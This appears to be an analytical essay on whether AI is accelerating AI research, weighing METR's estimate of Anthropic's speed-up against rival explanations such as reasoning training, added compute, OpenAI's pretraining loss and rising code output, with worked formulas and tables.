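A one-time gain could produce the same graph as the start of a feedback loop. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted METR's data well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump with no change of slope did not fit well, mainly because of Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one can still make a case for the jump alone by looking only at public models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

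In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that now includes comments on METR's report, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) suggests that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may have had little to do with AI agents doing research. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their speed-up in late 2025 was of similar size, so perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

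This explanation accounts for why progress at each company sped up about twofold once, while progress in the industry's best models did not speed up twice. But two changes of similar size can have different causes. METR also had evidence beyond the graph. It claims that AI mostly explains why progress is *still* fast, which is compatible with reasoning training having started the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. If AI lets researchers think of and program more experiments, a company has good reason to give them more chips to run those experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

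software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, counted in doublings. Applying that share to the 80 percent that METR credits to AI leaves 44 percent. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half. METR's confidence about training compute does not rule out this objection, because a company can run far more experiments without growing its largest training runs any faster. The strength of the objection depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, which cannot be determined from the public figures.

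### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In November, its chief called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. These statements could both be true if each advance takes more work than the last, because AI could then contribute a great deal and only keep progress from slowing down. The situation may also have changed between the two statements.

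The difference between the companies may be real, since they could be using AI differently or be at different stages of automation. But the two assessments are hard to compare because Google DeepMind was describing its own progress, while the estimate for Anthropic comes from an outside evaluator.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Developers pretrain a language model to predict text before they teach it to answer questions or write programs. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code and reported it as log-perplexity.

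In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

However, that earlier rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through training after pretraining. OpenAI also tested on only a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

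Human work may explain much of the later fall. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. The unused ideas and computing power would be an overhang, and using it up would bring a one-time gain. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

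Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. The best score among models without reasoning training rose by only about seven points between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

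In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and gave the same warning about reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Broader measures of ability show no break matching OpenAI's sudden improvement in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until researchers understand the mismatch, a sevenfold change in the slope of loss is not evidence that AI systems became more capable seven times as fast.

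### More code is not the same as more research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. To estimate how much faster this made them as researchers, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) assumed that before AI they spent half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If these activities can partly replace each other and AI helps only with coding, an eightfold increase in code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

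Research also needs computing power, which AI coding tools do not supply. In Greenblatt's formula, which uses an exponent of 0.55, a 2.8-fold increase in labour speeds up research as a whole by a factor of only 1.77. An eightfold increase in code therefore less than doubles the speed of research, even though every line was as useful as before.

Some of the new code is probably less useful. AI systems may write more lines to do the same thing, and people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a whole statistical analysis for a single check and building a tool to draw a diagram of a project's tasks. The table shows the effect of two illustrative corrections.

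| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Increase in each researcher's output | Speed-up of research as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Twice as many lines for the same function | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| The same, and half of what remains adds nothing | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

Kwa thinks corrections as large as those in the last row are unlikely. His central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions, and nobody outside Anthropic has the data to measure how wordy or useful the code is.

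The estimate is less sensitive to how easily coding can replace other work, which is also uncertain. If coding replaces other work badly, researchers would spend less time on it as it became faster. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive, which would free many hours for other work. If coding replaces other work well, they would spend more time on it, so a smaller gain per hour would be enough. Over a wide range of assumptions, Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

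This reasoning assumes that people divide their time sensibly. They may write code because it has become more enjoyable, or because managers can count it. They can also misjudge how much AI helps. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but METR (2026) reports that their tasks took 19 percent longer with it. METR thinks AI probably was making programmers faster by early 2026, though its newer data are weak, partly because of changes in who took part.

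### Losses in the loop

Faster research still has to produce better AI researchers for the loop to continue. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that much of the benefit is lost. A runaway loop requires that models can keep improving their successors, that each improvement leads to a larger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

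Lambert's main example is that AI agents are good at narrow research tasks with a single score. An agent can try many changes to a small model and keep those that lower its loss. But a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more useful, and developers have to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving one number. He also thinks that using more agents brings more repetition, a problem that the experiments with similar copies suggested.

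He adds the "complexity brake" argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which holds that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen pointed to patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts depend on laws and business habits as well as inventiveness, so they are weaker evidence than the rising number of researchers needed for each doubling of chip density.

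METR's finding that AI still needs people for the most important parts of training supports Lambert's point about narrow tasks. The acceleration in Anthropic's scores fits less well with his forecast of roughly linear progress, though he expected at least a year of rapid improvement first. Software efficiency can also be growing exponentially while a capability index rises in a straight line, because each doubling of efficiency adds about the same number of points, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

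Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, tries to measure the strength of the loop in which AI helps to improve AI. He accepts that the loop already exists and expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies. But he argues that ideas keep getting harder to find, and that maintaining even the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Developers may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also thinks that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that AI's impressive output yields sharply diminishing returns. He concludes that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

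Suppose that a loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of equal size. A loop with a fifth of that strength would turn one improvement into

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

improvements in total, so feedback could never add more than 25 percent to progress from other sources. With a tenth of the necessary strength, it could add only 11 percent.

Naam saw no sign of acceleration when he published his estimate in September 2026. METR's assessment came out six weeks later. If AI added about 70 percent to Anthropic's earlier pace, the loop was stronger than this reading of Naam's estimate allows, though it could still be too weak to sustain itself. Naam's case is stronger if reasoning training or additional research compute caused most of the speed-up, or if Google DeepMind's steady pace is more typical. He acknowledged that he might be wrong and called for better data.

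### Why a doubled pace implies faster research

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up implies a much larger change in the research itself, even though it may seem modest for a company whose programmers produce eight times as much code. AI becomes more capable through both more training compute and better software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all the acceleration.

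Suppose software and compute each used to provide one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still provides one, software has to provide three, so software progress must triple. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that computing power also grows no faster than before, software progress rises only with the square root of labour productivity, so research labour has to become nine times as productive. The table applies the same calculation to METR's range of estimates.

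| Overall pace of progress | Pace of software progress | Required increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 21 times |

Cotra estimates that an overall doubling requires a gain of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The two figures are close, but this offers limited reassurance because programmers in METR's earlier trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

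Cotra's figure is much higher than Kwa's partly because they ask about different kinds of doubling. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of software research takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling the pace of overall progress without faster growth in training compute requires tripling the pace of software research, which takes about 7.4 times as much labour.

The weakest premise is that research compute grew no faster. If Anthropic increased compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli suggests, a 2.8-fold gain in software progress would need only about 2.8 times as much labour, instead of eight. This matches Kwa's estimate from the code figures, though possibly by coincidence. Cotra's argument is sound if its premises hold, but the required increase in labour could plausibly be from about threefold to more than tenfold.

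The result also bears on whether computing power limits the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour could not have doubled the pace if experiments were already a strict bottleneck. He therefore rejects the strongest version of the bottleneck view, but thinks a shortage of experiments or a reliance on algorithms that work only at larger scales could still become important later. He considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that.

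### Numbers, copying and rising difficulty

The number of human researchers now limits AI research less than it did, though people still limit progress wherever AI cannot work alone. Anthropic got more research done without waiting for people to be born, study and join the company, and Cotra estimates that it gained more than it could have by hiring. With a λ of 0.5, a laboratory would need a hundred times as many people to match a tenfold increase in everyone's speed. But no laboratory has published an experiment that separates the effect of more copies from the effect of better models, so the returns to running many copies are still largely untested.

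AI models avoid one delay that humans face, because every new copy of a model starts with all its trained abilities. METR measured the speed of the whole research process, so its data don't show how much this copying contributed. The data also don't show how well one generation of models passes its research findings to the next.

Knowledge still doesn't flow freely between companies. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because other developers might learn from it. If nostalgebraist is right, the benefits of reasoning training reached Anthropic about a year after they appeared at OpenAI, even though both companies could copy their own models perfectly. So the effective population size for a discovery may be one laboratory's researchers and AI systems, not the whole industry.

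Progress at Anthropic has sped up, but there is no evidence that research has stopped getting harder. Research could have become harder while AI added labour even faster, as Cotra assumes. Or new methods such as reasoning training could have made easier discoveries available, which Davidson thinks explains part of the acceleration. Google DeepMind's steady pace would fit a third possibility, in which AI's help and the growing difficulty roughly cancel out. Researchers would need separate records of labour, experiments and algorithmic progress over several years to tell these possibilities apart. METR saw some of Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them.
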